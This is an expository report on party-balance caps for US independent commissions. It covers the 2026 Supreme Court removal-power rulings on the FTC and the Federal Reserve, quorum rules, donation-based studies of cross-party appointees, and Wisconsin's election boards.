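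In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Roosevelt had reason to expect a win because the Court had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about an Oregon postmaster, that presidents could remove executive officers without the Senate's consent. But the justices reasoned that the FTC mainly helped Congress, by investigating and reporting, and the courts, by advising on remedies. They called these duties "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and concluded that Congress could limit the president's power to remove officers who did such work.

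Congress then used the same design for many other agencies, and party caps became part of the legal argument for it. When the Court narrowed the precedent in *Seila Law* (2020), it described the kind of body whose members could still be protected as a group of experts "balanced along partisan lines". A cap therefore helped an agency qualify for protection against removal without cause, which kept the minority members in their seats.

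### How the Court overruled it

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's opening words on the presidency, which place "the executive Power" in one person. He reasoned that a president needs officers to help carry out the laws, and that if those officers could act against the president's wishes and keep their jobs, voters could not hold the president responsible for what they did. He concluded that the power to remove them at will comes with the presidency and that Congress cannot limit it.

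He supported this with the debates of 1789, when the First Congress set up the executive departments. James Madison and his allies persuaded the House to drop a clause granting the president the power to remove the secretary of foreign affairs. They preferred wording that assumed the president already had the power, so that nobody would think it came from Congress.

Roberts considered the FTC's work executive power, including writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house, and suing companies on behalf of the United States under some 80 statutes. The Court had already admitted in 1988 that the FTC's powers were partly executive even in 1935, so in his view little of the old precedent remained, and the Court overruled the rest. Congress's decades of reliance on the precedent did not persuade him to keep it. He wrote that agencies insulated from the president are still subject to politics and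 often end up more dependent on Congress.

The holding covers only the FTC. Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power and left open whether the ruling applies to judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. Trump had already dismissed Democrats from other agencies, including those that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

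Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that presidents now control agencies with wide powers to make rules and judge disputes. Congress may have granted those powers because it believed no president would control the agencies, and any president can veto a bill to take the powers back. Gorsuch also listed the FEC among agencies whose members never had written protection against removal and whose independence had rested on practice. That makes the dismissal of the FEC's Ellen Weintraub harder to challenge.

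### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Congress creates the offices. She read the debates of 1789 differently, as an argument about whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal, and said no version of the bill settled whether Congress could limit the grounds for one. Roberts called those two questions "one and the same", because Congress cannot limit in any way a power that belongs to the president alone.

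Much of the case depends on whether the 1789 Congress recognised a power that belonged only to the president or a default that Congress could adjust. Later practice matters a great deal if it was a default, but could not change a power that was the president's alone. Congress first protected the members of a regulatory commission from removal in 1887, and more than a dozen presidents went along with laws of this kind. The majority replied that the Court had struck down the legislative veto in 1983 even though Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions.

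Sotomayor also described the design as having interdependent parts: several members, seats for both parties, long terms and protection against removal. Without that protection, she wrote, a balance rule can "easily be evaded simply by firing all Commissioners of the opposite party", and she pointed to the FTC as proof. Dismissals can also cut long terms short, and enough of them could reduce a commission to its chair.

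The majority did not dispute this description of party balance. It treated the question as irrelevant, because a useful design can still be unconstitutional.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the board of the Federal Reserve, which sets US monetary policy. Its governors serve fourteen-year terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". In August 2025 Trump told Governor Lisa Cook that he was removing her over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. Lower courts let her stay in office while she sued.

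The Court left those orders in place by five votes to four. Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in the FTC case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out what the majority decided:

- Courts can review whether a president had cause to remove a governor.
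- A governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing.
- The cause must be substantial, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.
- The protection itself is constitutional.

The justices ruled against Trump on procedure, without deciding whether the allegations against Cook were true or would be enough to remove her. Roberts wrote that the government's position would turn for-cause protection into "at-will employment" (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

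The majority justified the difference with history. Early Congresses chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced the supply of money and were largely outside the president's control. Private shareholders chose the First Bank's directors, and the president could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25. Roberts took this as evidence that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy away from politics, and he treated the Federal Reserve as the banks' modern successor. He also noted the "ruinous financial panics" that followed when the country had no central bank, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* (2026).

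Justices on both sides doubted the distinction. When the Court first signalled it in a 2025 order calling the Federal Reserve "uniquely structured", Kagan wrote that the Fed's independence rested on the same foundations as that of the labour board and other agencies, as Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reports. Sotomayor asked why history should protect only bodies that influence monetary policy, and noted that the Federal Reserve can also seek fines of up to $1 million a day. Justice Clarence Thomas, by contrast, would have avoided the constitutional question or struck the protection down. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

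The historical argument is hard to extend to newer agencies, including a federal keyholder body, because few have a predecessor from the 1790s. It also has an odd result for party balance. The Federal Reserve's board is the one major commission whose members' protection from removal the Court has confirmed, and Congress never required it to include both parties.

### What the ruling leaves of party caps

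The Court did not rule on party caps, and nobody had asked it to. The majority mentioned party balance only in a list of ways lower courts had tried to make sense of *Humphrey's Executor*, one of which was to protect only agencies balanced between the parties. Roberts offered the list as evidence that the precedent was unworkable.

The caps are therefore still law, and Trump may not appoint a fourth Republican to the FTC. In earlier cases the Court has struck down an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force, and a footnote in the majority opinion defends that approach.

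A president can now remove the other party's members from a commission by letter. Previously, a president had to wait for their terms to end and then leave the seats empty, which could take years. Removal at will also eliminates most of the benefit that Feinstein and Hemel saw in party caps for an incoming president, who no longer has to wait for departures.

A party cap still limits a president who wants to fill every seat, and it gives the Senate a reason to expect nominees from both parties, although the president can dismiss them afterwards. Minority members who stay will know that the president can remove them over a vote. How much that changes their behaviour is uncertain, because commissions have worked under the new rule for only a few months.

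To strengthen party caps, Congress could, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, require a quorum before an agency acts, or more votes than one party can supply. On a five-member commission with a cap of three, a four-vote rule would force the majority to win over at least one other member. A president who fired the minority would then leave the agency unable to act. The Court has never questioned general rules about agency procedure, so this may be lawful even now. The drawback is that the agency could stall, as the FEC has, and an agency that protects consumers or workers can't help them while it waits for members.

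### The privacy board's lost quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows what a quorum rule adds. It reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance, and reports on whether they respect people's rights. Like the FTC, it has five seats and a cap of three per party. Before appointing someone from another party, the president must also consult that party's leaders in Congress.

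In January 2025 the privacy board had three Democrats, one Republican and a vacancy. Trump dismissed the Democrats, including the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who was due to leave anyway. The Record reports that the board could not open or close projects with only its Republican member left, though staff could continue work that members had approved.

The two agencies had the same cap, and in both a president dismissed all the Democrats. The difference lay in their quorum rules.

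| | FTC | Privacy board |
|---|---|---|
| Seats and party cap | Five seats, three per party | Five seats, three per party |
| Quorum | A majority of the members in office | Three members |
| Source of the quorum rule | The commission's own rules | Statute |
| Members left after the dismissals | Two Republicans | One Republican |
| Result | Kept working | Could not open or close projects |

The FTC's quorum shrinks as members leave, so two commissioners can act, and even one could. The privacy board's quorum is fixed, so each departure brings it closer to being unable to act. Under the FTC's rule, the remaining Republican could have run the privacy board alone.

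A fixed quorum of three would not have protected the FTC's minority for long, though. The two Republicans would have had to stop acting in March 2025, but Meador's confirmation in April would have given them a quorum again. Two more Republicans would likewise restore the privacy board's quorum without any Democrats. To guarantee that one party cannot act alone, a quorum must be larger than the party cap, which means at least four members at both agencies. Even then, the fourth member could be an independent.

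The two bodies also differ in what happens when they stop working. Companies gain when the FTC stops, because it brings fewer cases against them, whereas shutting down the privacy board removes one of the government's own overseers. A president who dislikes oversight has little reason to fill the board's seats, and the dismissals did not end any work that the White House wanted the board to do.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their case differed from Slaughter's because the board's statute has no clause limiting removal. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton still ruled for them. He found from the board's "structure and function" that Congress had meant to limit the president's power to remove members, according to Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court voids termination of directors*. A board whose members the president can dismiss at will has trouble investigating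 the president's agencies.

On 1 July 2025 the D.C. Circuit suspended the reinstatement order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). After the Supreme Court agreed to hear Slaughter's case, the appeals judges took the privacy case off their calendar and put it on hold (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The only full ruling on the law favored the two members, but it did not get them their seats back.

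The FTC decision did not settle LeBlanc and Felten's claim. Roberts left room for removal limits at bodies that exercise no executive power, and he distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The privacy board investigates and reports but cannot fine or sue anyone, which gives them an argument that Slaughter lacked. Unlike Slaughter, though, they need a court to find a limit on removal that Congress never wrote into the statute.

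### Whether a cap intrudes on the president's choice

Removal at will has weakened party caps in practice, but some lawyers want courts to strike them down altogether. Krotoszynski and colleagues made that case in 2015, in *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism*. The Constitution lets the president nominate officers and the Senate reject them. A cap adds a restriction by Congress as a whole, because it rules out otherwise qualified people because of their party. The paper argues that this does not fit the Court's recent decisions, which insist that the president must be able to control those who carry out the laws.

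Defenders of party caps usually reply that Congress has always set qualifications for the offices it creates. Even Chief Justice William Howard Taft, whose *Myers* opinion is the main authority for a strong removal power, accepted such qualifications unless they were so narrow that Congress would in effect be choosing the officer. A cap leaves the president a very wide choice, including independents and members of small parties, and the president can also leave the seat empty. Defenders add that presidents have followed these rules since the 1880s.

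The opponents can answer that requiring someone to know something about the job is different from requiring them to belong to the right party. The main question is then whether the cap serves a purpose related to the work. People who think a mixed commission makes fairer decisions will see party as relevant, just as experience is, while those who think commissioners should carry out the president's policy will see the cap as an obstacle.

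The argument has rarely reached a court in a form that judges could decide. In 1993 the National Rifle Association told a federal appeals court that the FEC's party limit interfered with the president's power to appoint. The judges declined to rule on this because they could not tell whether the president would have chosen different people without the limit. Courts would have a clearer case if a president exceeded a cap and someone challenged the appointment.

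The FTC ruling helps both opponents and defenders of party caps. It weakens the argument that caps are justified by long practice, since 140 years of for-cause protection did not persuade the majority. Opponents are also likely to quote Roberts's statement that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with officers "with whom he cannot work". But he was writing about removal, and in the same sentence he accepted that the Senate can reject a president's preferred nominees. Defenders can add that caps now intrude less on the president's power, because a president who has to appoint a Democrat can dismiss that Democrat the next day.

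### Citizens who belong to neither party

Balance rules also draw objections from people they may shut out of public office. James Adams, a Delaware lawyer, challenged the state's rules for choosing judges on that ground. Delaware's constitution lets no party hold more than a bare majority of the seats on its main courts. For three of those courts, it also reserved the remaining seats for the other major party, so an independent could not become a judge there.

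Adams argued that Delaware was denying him a job because of his political association, which the First Amendment generally forbids. Governments may require party membership for some posts, mostly those that involve making policy for elected leaders. A federal appeals court agreed with Adams that judgeships are not such posts. The state responded that the rules had given its courts a reputation for fairness, which matters to the many companies that settle their disputes there.

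The Supreme Court did not resolve that disagreement. In *Carney v. Adams* (2020) it ruled unanimously that Adams had no standing to sue because he had not shown that he was "able and ready" to apply for a judgeship. During his years as a Democrat, he had not applied for posts that were open to him. He left the party shortly before he sued, after reading a law review article that questioned the rules.

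Adams sued again. The new case ended in a 2023 settlement that stopped Delaware from enforcing the major-party rule but left the bare-majority rule in force. As a result, no higher court has decided whether either rule is constitutional.

The surviving rule resembles the federal caps. Under the FTC's cap, an independent can take any vacant seat. The cap excludes only members of a party that already has three commissioners, and they become eligible again when one of the three leaves. Adams's objection is therefore much stronger against a law that names the parties entitled to seats than against one that only limits how many seats a party may hold.

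## Who fills the other party's seats: a study of 578 appointees

Because a party cap restricts only party membership, a president who has already appointed the maximum from one party can comply by choosing an ally who belongs to the other. For decades, many people who studied federal commissions assumed that presidents did this. If they were right, a balance rule would do little to prevent capture, even with every seat filled and every member protected from dismissal.

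### Allies with the other party's label

The best-known version of this complaint comes from *Appointments to the Regulatory Agencies*, a Senate committee report by Graham and Kramer (1976). They looked at appointments between 1949 and 1974 to the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. They concluded that presidents of neither party had given the opposition's seats to "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party, and that those appointees typically supported the president who chose them.

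The report gave strong examples. President Nixon gave a Democratic seat on the FCC to James Quello, who had donated $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign. One of President Eisenhower's Democrats at the FTC had little connection to the party except that his father had run for vice-president in 1908. The same complaint came up after the report, in the 1990s, when Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, accused President Clinton of filling Republican seats with "Clinton Republicans".

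Examples can't show how common the practice was, and for half a century hardly anyone measured it. In 1964 the political scientists Stuart Nagel and Martin Lubin compared commissioners at seven agencies by how often they sided with consumers, workers and small businesses. Among Republican commissioners, 46% of those appointed by Democratic presidents were more liberal than their agency's average, compared with 33% of those appointed by Republican presidents. That fits the complaint, but the method was crude, because someone had to decide which rulings were liberal and each agency's average changed with its membership.

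### Scoring appointees by their donations

Feinstein and Hemel, in *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*, write that they expected to find presidents of both parties gaming the rules. They listed 722 people whom six presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. All but one of the agencies had a balance rule in its statute. They looked for each person's political donations and found enough to score 578 people, or 80%. Of these, 362 belonged to the president's party and 216 were cross-party appointees.

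The scores come from a database that the political scientist Adam Bonica built from more than 130 million contributions to federal, state and local campaigns. An algorithm places donors close together if they give to the same candidates, and candidates close together if the same people fund them. The scale runs from −2 for the most liberal donors to +2 for the most conservative, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. For members of Congress, these scores have a correlation of 0.92 with scores based on their votes, which is a good reason to think that donations reflect political views.

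Presidents could also have evaded the caps by appointing friendly independents, but they almost never did. Feinstein and Hemel found only seven cases in which a president gave an independent a seat that the cap closed to the president's own party. In five of them, the independent's work history, such as a previous job with an opposition senator, suggested sympathy with the opposition.

### The change in the mid-1990s

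The table gives the average score of each president's appointees. The gap is the distance between the two groups.

| President | Same-party appointees | Cross-party appointees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama (2009–14) | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

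Even under Carter and Reagan, cross-party appointees differed from the president's own partisans, but not by much, and the two groups overlapped. Reagan's Democrats averaged almost exactly the middle of the scale. The Carter figures cover only 20 people, and the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.6. The Reagan figures cover 94, so the finding that the gap started small doesn't depend on the Carter data.

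The overlap mostly disappeared under Clinton. Dole's "Clinton Republicans" were, on average, nearly as conservative as the Republicans George W. Bush later appointed. Feinstein and Hemel also looked separately at the 347 appointments from 2000 to 2014. Within each party, appointees had virtually the same spread of scores whether a Democratic or a Republican president had chosen them.

Graham and Kramer's complaint was fair for the period they described, the 1950s, 1960s and early 1970s, and data from the years just after their report support a milder version of it. People kept repeating their conclusion long after it had stopped being true.

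### Agencies without a written rule

The gap might have widened even without the balance rules if presidents had started appointing opponents everywhere, perhaps to look bipartisan. To test this, Feinstein and Hemel used scores for 2,318 people to compare appointees at the 23 agencies with those in other senior posts that need Senate approval but have no cap, such as department secretaries and their deputies.

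Under Reagan and the elder Bush, appointees to agencies with balance rules and appointees to other posts each formed a single cluster around the president's own views. From Clinton onwards, a second cluster appeared on the other side of the scale, but only at the agencies with balance rules. By Obama's time, these agencies had two clusters of nearly equal size, one near −1 and one near +1, while appointees to the other posts still formed one. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the rules matter, because the same presidents made both sets of appointments in the same years.

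The National Labor Relations Board is the only agency in the group without a statutory party limit. The House passed one in 1947, but Congress left it out of the final law. Since the 1950s presidents have by custom held their own party to three of the five seats, and the custom seems to have worked as well as a law. Republicans appointed by Democratic presidents averaged 0.75 at the board and 0.78 at the agencies with statutory limits. Democrats appointed by Republican presidents averaged −0.34 at the board and −0.50 at the other agencies, a difference well within chance.

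The labour board comparison is thin, though, because it includes only six cross-party appointees after 2000, partly because seats there often stood empty during fights over nominations. The board has no holdover provision, so a senator who delays a nominee also keeps the seat vacant. Donation scores cover only people who took office, so the averages don't show when a president or the Senate keeps an opponent off a commission.

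### How far to trust donations

Donations are an imperfect guide to appointees' views, because some appointees may have given money to help get their jobs. But Feinstein and Hemel cite surveys in which donors rank a candidate's ideology well above the chance of gaining access. They also found that FCC commissioners' giving barely changed in the eight years after appointment. A secret liberal who had posed as a Republican to win confirmation would probably have changed their giving in that time.

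A subtler worry is that ambitious lawyers donate to whoever is on their party's ticket, just to show which party they support. Their scores would then move apart as the candidates did, even if their own opinions didn't change. The distance between the average Republican and the average Democratic candidate did grow, from about 1.1 in 1980 to 2.0 in 2014, nearly as much as it grew among appointees.

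Feinstein and Hemel accept that this could explain part of the trend, but they point out that a third of the FCC commissioners in their data had given to candidates of both parties, which doesn't fit well with donating to signal loyalty. Drifting candidates also can't easily explain why the gap in the table between Democrats picked by Republican presidents and those picked by Democratic presidents shrank, from about half a point for Reagan's and Carter's appointees to less than a tenth of a point for the younger Bush's and Clinton's.

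### Votes at the FCC

Votes are a more direct test than donations, but the FCC is one of the few agencies whose members disagree in public often enough to provide one. *Measuring Agency Preferences* (Ho 2010) uses 94,693 votes that 46 commissioners cast in 17,879 FCC proceedings between 1965 and 2006. Its statistical model places commissioners on a line according to who voted with whom when they disagreed, so nobody has to label a decision liberal or conservative beforehand.

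A commissioner's own party largely explained the pattern. Ho found few appointees who belonged to the other party in name but shared the president's views. Since 1980, minority appointees have been more extreme than members from the president's party, and the most conservative commissioner in the study was a Republican appointed by Clinton.

Ho also asked 246 communications experts to rate the same commissioners, and 78 replied. Their ratings divided clearly by the commissioner's own party and hardly at all by the party of the appointing president. Two measures with different weaknesses therefore agree with the donation scores. About five survey respondents seem to have read the scale backwards, and one or two apparently tried to make a favourite look more moderate.

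Brown and Candeub (2010), in *Partisans & Partisan Commissions*, studied more than 8,000 final FCC orders from 1977 to 2003 and concluded, by contrast, that the agency was not obviously partisan. Most of the orders were unanimous. Some commissioners dissented far more than others in the same party, and these individual differences explained dissent better than party did.

The two findings are more compatible than they seem. Ho's model uses only cases in which someone disagreed, so it can show that commissioners split by party when they disagree, but not how often they disagree. Brown and Candeub also counted routine business. A commission can agree on most licences and penalties and still split by party on the few decisions that people remember, much as both sides found at the FEC.

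### Why presidents choose real opponents

Presidents would presumably rather have allies in every seat. Feinstein and Hemel weigh two explanations for why presidents stopped getting allies in the other party's seats, and describe both in market terms.

Partisan sorting changed the supply of candidates. A president filling the other party's seat needs someone who knows the field and belongs to that party. In the 1970s the pool of such people included many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats. By the 1990s conservative southern Democrats had moved to the Republican Party and liberal Republicans had become scarce, so a Democratic president looking for a qualified Republican found mostly conservatives.

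Under the demand-side explanation, opposition senators may insist on a genuine member of their party, and the president has to give way if they have the votes to reject the nominee. Cross-party appointees should then be furthest from the president ideologically when the opposition controls the Senate.

Feinstein and Hemel tested the demand theory against all 216 cross-party appointments. When the opposition held the Senate, presidents' cross-party choices were about 0.2 closer to the president's own position, the opposite of what the theory implies. Time mattered much more, with each year adding roughly 0.04 to the distance, or about 0.4 in a decade.

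The study also examined three moments when the opposition's power in the Senate changed abruptly under Obama. Democrats gained a 60-seat majority in July 2009, enough to overcome any Republican attempt to block a vote. They lost it in early 2010, and in November 2013 they changed the rules so that a simple majority was enough. If the opposition's power affected whom Obama appointed, his Republican appointees should have become more liberal, then more conservative, then more liberal again. Only the first shift went the expected way. After the 2013 change, when Republicans had the least power to object, Obama's Republican appointees were 0.18 more conservative than in the year before.

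Another possibility is that candidates became easier to research, which made it harder to pass off an ally as an opponent. The FEC put a searchable database of donors online in July 1998, but Feinstein and Hemel found no jump or change of pace around that date.

The case against the Senate explanation is weaker than these tests suggest, because they measure the opposition's power by counting its seats. Brown and Candeub blame part of the rise in partisanship on a Senate practice of considering a nominee only alongside one from the other party. Ho attributes the more extreme minority members to vote-trading and nominations in batches. An opposition leader who can hold up the president's nominees until the package includes an acceptable nominee from the leader's own party has leverage whether that party holds 41 seats or 55.

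Feinstein and Hemel reply that presidents often rejected the leaders' suggestions, and that the leaders' own ideology had hardly changed. Mitch McConnell, who led Senate Republicans under Obama, has almost the same donation score as Howard Baker, who led them under Carter. But a leader's own score does not reliably predict whom that leader recommends, and one account they cite describes McConnell as unusually determined to promote conservatives.

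Sorting and bargaining probably both played a part, since leaders who suggest names draw on the same sorted pool. Which one mattered more is important for anyone designing a new body. If it was mainly sorting, a party cap will produce genuine opponents whenever a president fills the seat. If it was mainly bargaining, the cap's effect depends on the opposition having something to trade.

### What a genuine minority does

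Scholars have three main accounts of the effects of having real opponents on a commission. All three assume that cross-party members truly differ from the president. The donation data support that assumption, but they don't show that any of the three effects occurs.

The monitoring account treats minority members as a fire alarm for Congress and the courts. Legislators can't read every agency decision, but they can pay attention when a commissioner dissents. Some evidence supports both parts of this account. According to Communications Daily's *SCOTUS' Major Questions Doctrine Seen Driving Increased Dissent Votes at FCC* (2024), the Republican minority was dissenting more and often argued that the agency lacked the legal power to act. A company that wants to sue can use that argument. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that congressional oversight hearings change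 how agencies behave, so a dissent that leads to a hearing can affect the agency.

Minority members can raise the alarm only if they know what is going on. In 2008 a House committee's majority staff accused the FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, of withholding from the other commissioners data for a report to Congress until seven in the evening before the vote. Martin answered that he had followed the same procedures as earlier chairmen. If so, the problem may have predated him. Gratitude to the president who appointed them may also keep members quiet. Lee Epstein and Eric Posner found that Supreme Court justices side with the government more often while the president who appointed them is still in office, and commissioners might do the same.

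The deliberation account is based on group polarisation. In an early experiment, students in Paris who mildly approved of President Charles de Gaulle approved of him more after discussing him, and their mild dislike of the United States also grew. This happens partly because people want to look good to the group and partly because they hear arguments from only one side. A member from the other party could interrupt both processes.

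The closest evidence from government concerns judges. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles, 2009) reports that federal appeals judges reviewing agency decisions vote most politically when presidents of the same party appointed everyone on the panel. But judges sit in small groups and have to agree on reasons, while commissioners have their own staff, regularly hear from lobbyists and often arrive with settled views. Experiments suggest that people moderate their views most in mixed groups when the questions are new to them, and a commissioner in the fourth year of service has already faced most of the questions that come up. The paper also raises the possibility that requiring mixed membership could make people think of themselves as party representatives.

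To deliberate, members also need a say in what the group discusses. Experts in Ho's survey rated Republican FCC chairs as much more conservative than their votes implied, perhaps because chairs shape what comes to a vote. The experts may also have held chairs responsible for whatever the commission did. Phillips (2023) found that most federal commissions give their chairs control over staff and agenda, so even a majority can't pass a rule that the chair refuses to put to a vote. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) describe ordinary commissioners as "on the ropes". Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argues in *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* that outvoted members still have significant influence, but a strong chair limits how much.

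The obstruction account is the lawyers' complaint that presidents must rely on "political enemies". The Justice Department made an early version of it in 1989, when it listed balance rules among ten kinds of law that weaken the presidency. Sorting strengthens this complaint, because the other party's appointees now really are opponents, but it also strengthens Feinstein and Hemel's reply that balance rules help an incoming president. Neal Devins and David Lewis found that presidents taking over from the other party needed 13 to 14 months on average to get a majority from their own party, and 26 months to get a majority of their own appointees.

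Krotoszynski and colleagues objected on constitutional grounds mainly to combining a balance rule with protection against removal. They would have let Congress choose either one alone. The Supreme Court has ended that protection at the FTC, and probably at most similar agencies, so the balance rules that remain are much closer to what they would accept.

### More genuine opponents, harder compromises

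Feinstein and Hemel conclude hopefully that polarisation elsewhere has made these commissions more diverse. But it has also left the members with less in common. Under Reagan, many Democratic commissioners held views that a moderate Republican could accept. By Obama's time, the views of the two parties' commissioners were nearly two standard deviations apart, and few members remained in the middle to broker a deal.

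The effect of this distance between members depends on the voting rule. A majority of three on a five-member commission can outvote two determined opponents, who will write dissents. Technology Policy Institute's *The Partisan FCC* reports that a larger share of votes on FCC orders split along party lines under Tom Wheeler, chairman in Obama's second term, than under earlier chairs back to 1994, on average. The commission still made its decisions. On a body that needs votes from both sides, the same distance can prevent a decision.

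The FEC is the obvious example, but deadlocks there were still rare in 2003, even though cross-party appointees had become genuine opponents by the late 1990s. Appointing real partisans made deadlock possible but not certain.

Today, reserving seats on a keyholder body for the other party would therefore probably produce keyholders whom the president could not count on, as the designers of such rules intended. Signatures from both parties, if a rule required them, would also be harder to get than in 1980. Some American states have tried to avoid this tradeoff by looking for neutral members instead.

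### Empty seats after 2014

The data stop in 2014, but President Trump's first term began with the same pattern. In 2017 he nominated Richard Glick, the chief lawyer for the Democrats on the Senate energy committee and a regular Democratic donor, to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Feinstein and Hemel thought it was too early to say whether the pattern would last, and warned that presidents could tilt a commission by filling their own party's seats quickly and stalling on the other party's.

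In March 2025 the White House press secretary answered "No" when a reporter asked whether Trump would appoint Democrats to independent commissions (The Washington Times, 2025). A president who leaves the opposition's seats empty does not need to look for conservative Democrats to fill them. The finding that cross-party appointees are genuine opponents may still be true, but it now applies to very few new appointments.

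The old practice of filling the other party's seats with friendly members of that party has not returned, either. One reason may be that leaving a seat vacant is easier, and dismissing whoever holds it is now legal. But too many vacancies can leave a commission without a quorum. By July 2026 the FCC had three members, the fewest that can act, and only one of them, Anna Gomez, was a Democrat. In *The Particular Dangers of Slaughter's Impact on the FCC*, Levin (2026) doubted reports that Trump would dismiss her, because the Republican chairman would then have no quorum for major changes he wanted, such as revising the rules on who may own broadcasters. If Levin is right, the quorum rule protects Gomez's seat more than the party cap does.

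## Even splits against neutral members in US states: Wisconsin and redistricting

Wisconsin has tried both neutral members and an even party split to keep one party from running its elections. A board of retired judges supervised them from 2008 to 2016, and a commission with three members from each party has done so since. States that have taken redistricting away from their legislatures face a similar choice. Virginia's redistricting commission has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. New Jersey adds one neutral member who breaks ties, and California adds several people from neither party and requires votes from all three groups.

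### Wisconsin's board of retired judges

Before 2008, party appointees ran Wisconsin's elections agency. Sinclair (2015), in *Wisconsin Government Accountability Board*, traces the agency's replacement to its partisan rulings and to a scandal in which prosecutors charged lawmakers from both parties with turning their Capitol offices into campaign operations. Legislators from both parties then voted to merge the agency with the state's ethics board, and the new Government Accountability Board began work in 2008.

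Six retired judges sat on Wisconsin's Government Accountability Board. A panel of appeals court judges proposed candidates, the governor chose from their list, and the state Senate voted on the choice, so party leaders could not propose their own. The Associated Press described the board as the only nonpartisan elections and oversight board in the country. Mike Haas, who ran its elections division, told WUWM (2016), a Milwaukee radio station, that the judges "were not afraid to disagree" but looked for consensus whenever they could.

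The board's trouble began when it approved an investigation into whether Governor Scott Walker's campaign had illegally coordinated with conservative groups during his 2012 recall election. The state supreme court ended the investigation in July 2015, ruling that the conduct was legal. That autumn, Republicans, who controlled both chambers of the legislature, passed a bill to abolish the board. WUWM's *Gov. Walker Eliminates GAB, Revises Campaign Finance Laws* (2015) reports that Walker signed it in December.

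Republican leaders said that the board had overstepped its powers and that its staff, rather than the judges, made the decisions. They had some evidence of poor management, since state auditors had found in 2014 that the board was behind on checks for voters with felony convictions. But the usual response to such delays is a new director or a bigger budget, so the investigation better explains why legislators wanted a different kind of body.

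The judges could investigate a governor without the agreement of anyone from the governor's party. On the commissions that replaced the board, an investigation can start only if at least one appointee from each party votes for it. The judges also had no party leader who had chosen them and would defend them. Democrats voted against abolishing the board but were in the minority.

### Three appointees from each party

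The law that abolished the board split its work between an Elections Commission and an Ethics Commission from 30 June 2016, according to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *About the Ethics Commission*. The Elections Commission has six members with five-year terms. The majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the speaker and minority leader of the Assembly, the lower house, each appoint one. The governor appoints the other two with the Senate's consent, choosing one from each of two lists drawn up by the parties' legislative leaders.

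If a legislative chamber changes hands, its majority and minority leaders swap titles and the commission still has three members from each party. Any decision except a procedural one needs two-thirds of the members, or four votes. The Federal Election Commission also has six seats and a four-vote requirement. But Wisconsin's party leaders fill four of the six seats themselves, so a governor can't shut the commission down by failing to nominate anyone.

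The commissioners have agreed on some large decisions, each of which needed at least one vote from each party. In 2020, early in the pandemic, they voted unanimously to send applications for postal ballots to about 2.7 million registered voters. In October 2026 they approved guidance for local clerks on what to do if federal law enforcement officers came to polling places (Scott Bauer, *Wisconsin election officials issue guidance for handling federal agents at polls*, Associated Press, 2026). They also ordered the city of Madison not to count 23 postal ballots that reached polling places after the deadline in April 2026, although a judge later disagreed.

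Other votes have tied. In late 2019 a judge ordered the commission to remove about 200,000 people from the voter rolls because they might have moved. The Republican commissioners wanted to obey at once and the Democrats wanted to wait for an appeal, so the commission did nothing and the names stayed on the rolls. The judge held the three Democrats in contempt, but an appeals court suspended the orders a day later. In 2021 the state supreme court ruled that the commission had no duty to remove the names.

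In August 2020 the commissioners split three to three on whether to accept disputed signatures for the Green Party's presidential candidate. Without those signatures, the candidate was short of the required number and stayed off the ballot.

Both ties gave the Democratic commissioners what they had voted for, because each dispute started from a default that favoured them. If clerks had already removed the 200,000 names and the commission had been voting on whether to restore them, a tie would have favoured the Republicans. These examples can't show how often the commission deadlocks.

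### The administrator nobody could replace

The commission's administrator is the state's chief election official. Appointing one takes four votes, a majority of all the commissioners, and then the Senate's consent. Haas was the first administrator, and the Republican Senate rejected him in January 2018. Commissioners from both parties then chose Meagan Wolfe unanimously, according to the Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Unanimous Supreme Court Decision Affirms Wolfe Can Remain in Administrator Position*. The Senate confirmed her in 2019 for a term that ended on 1 July 2023.

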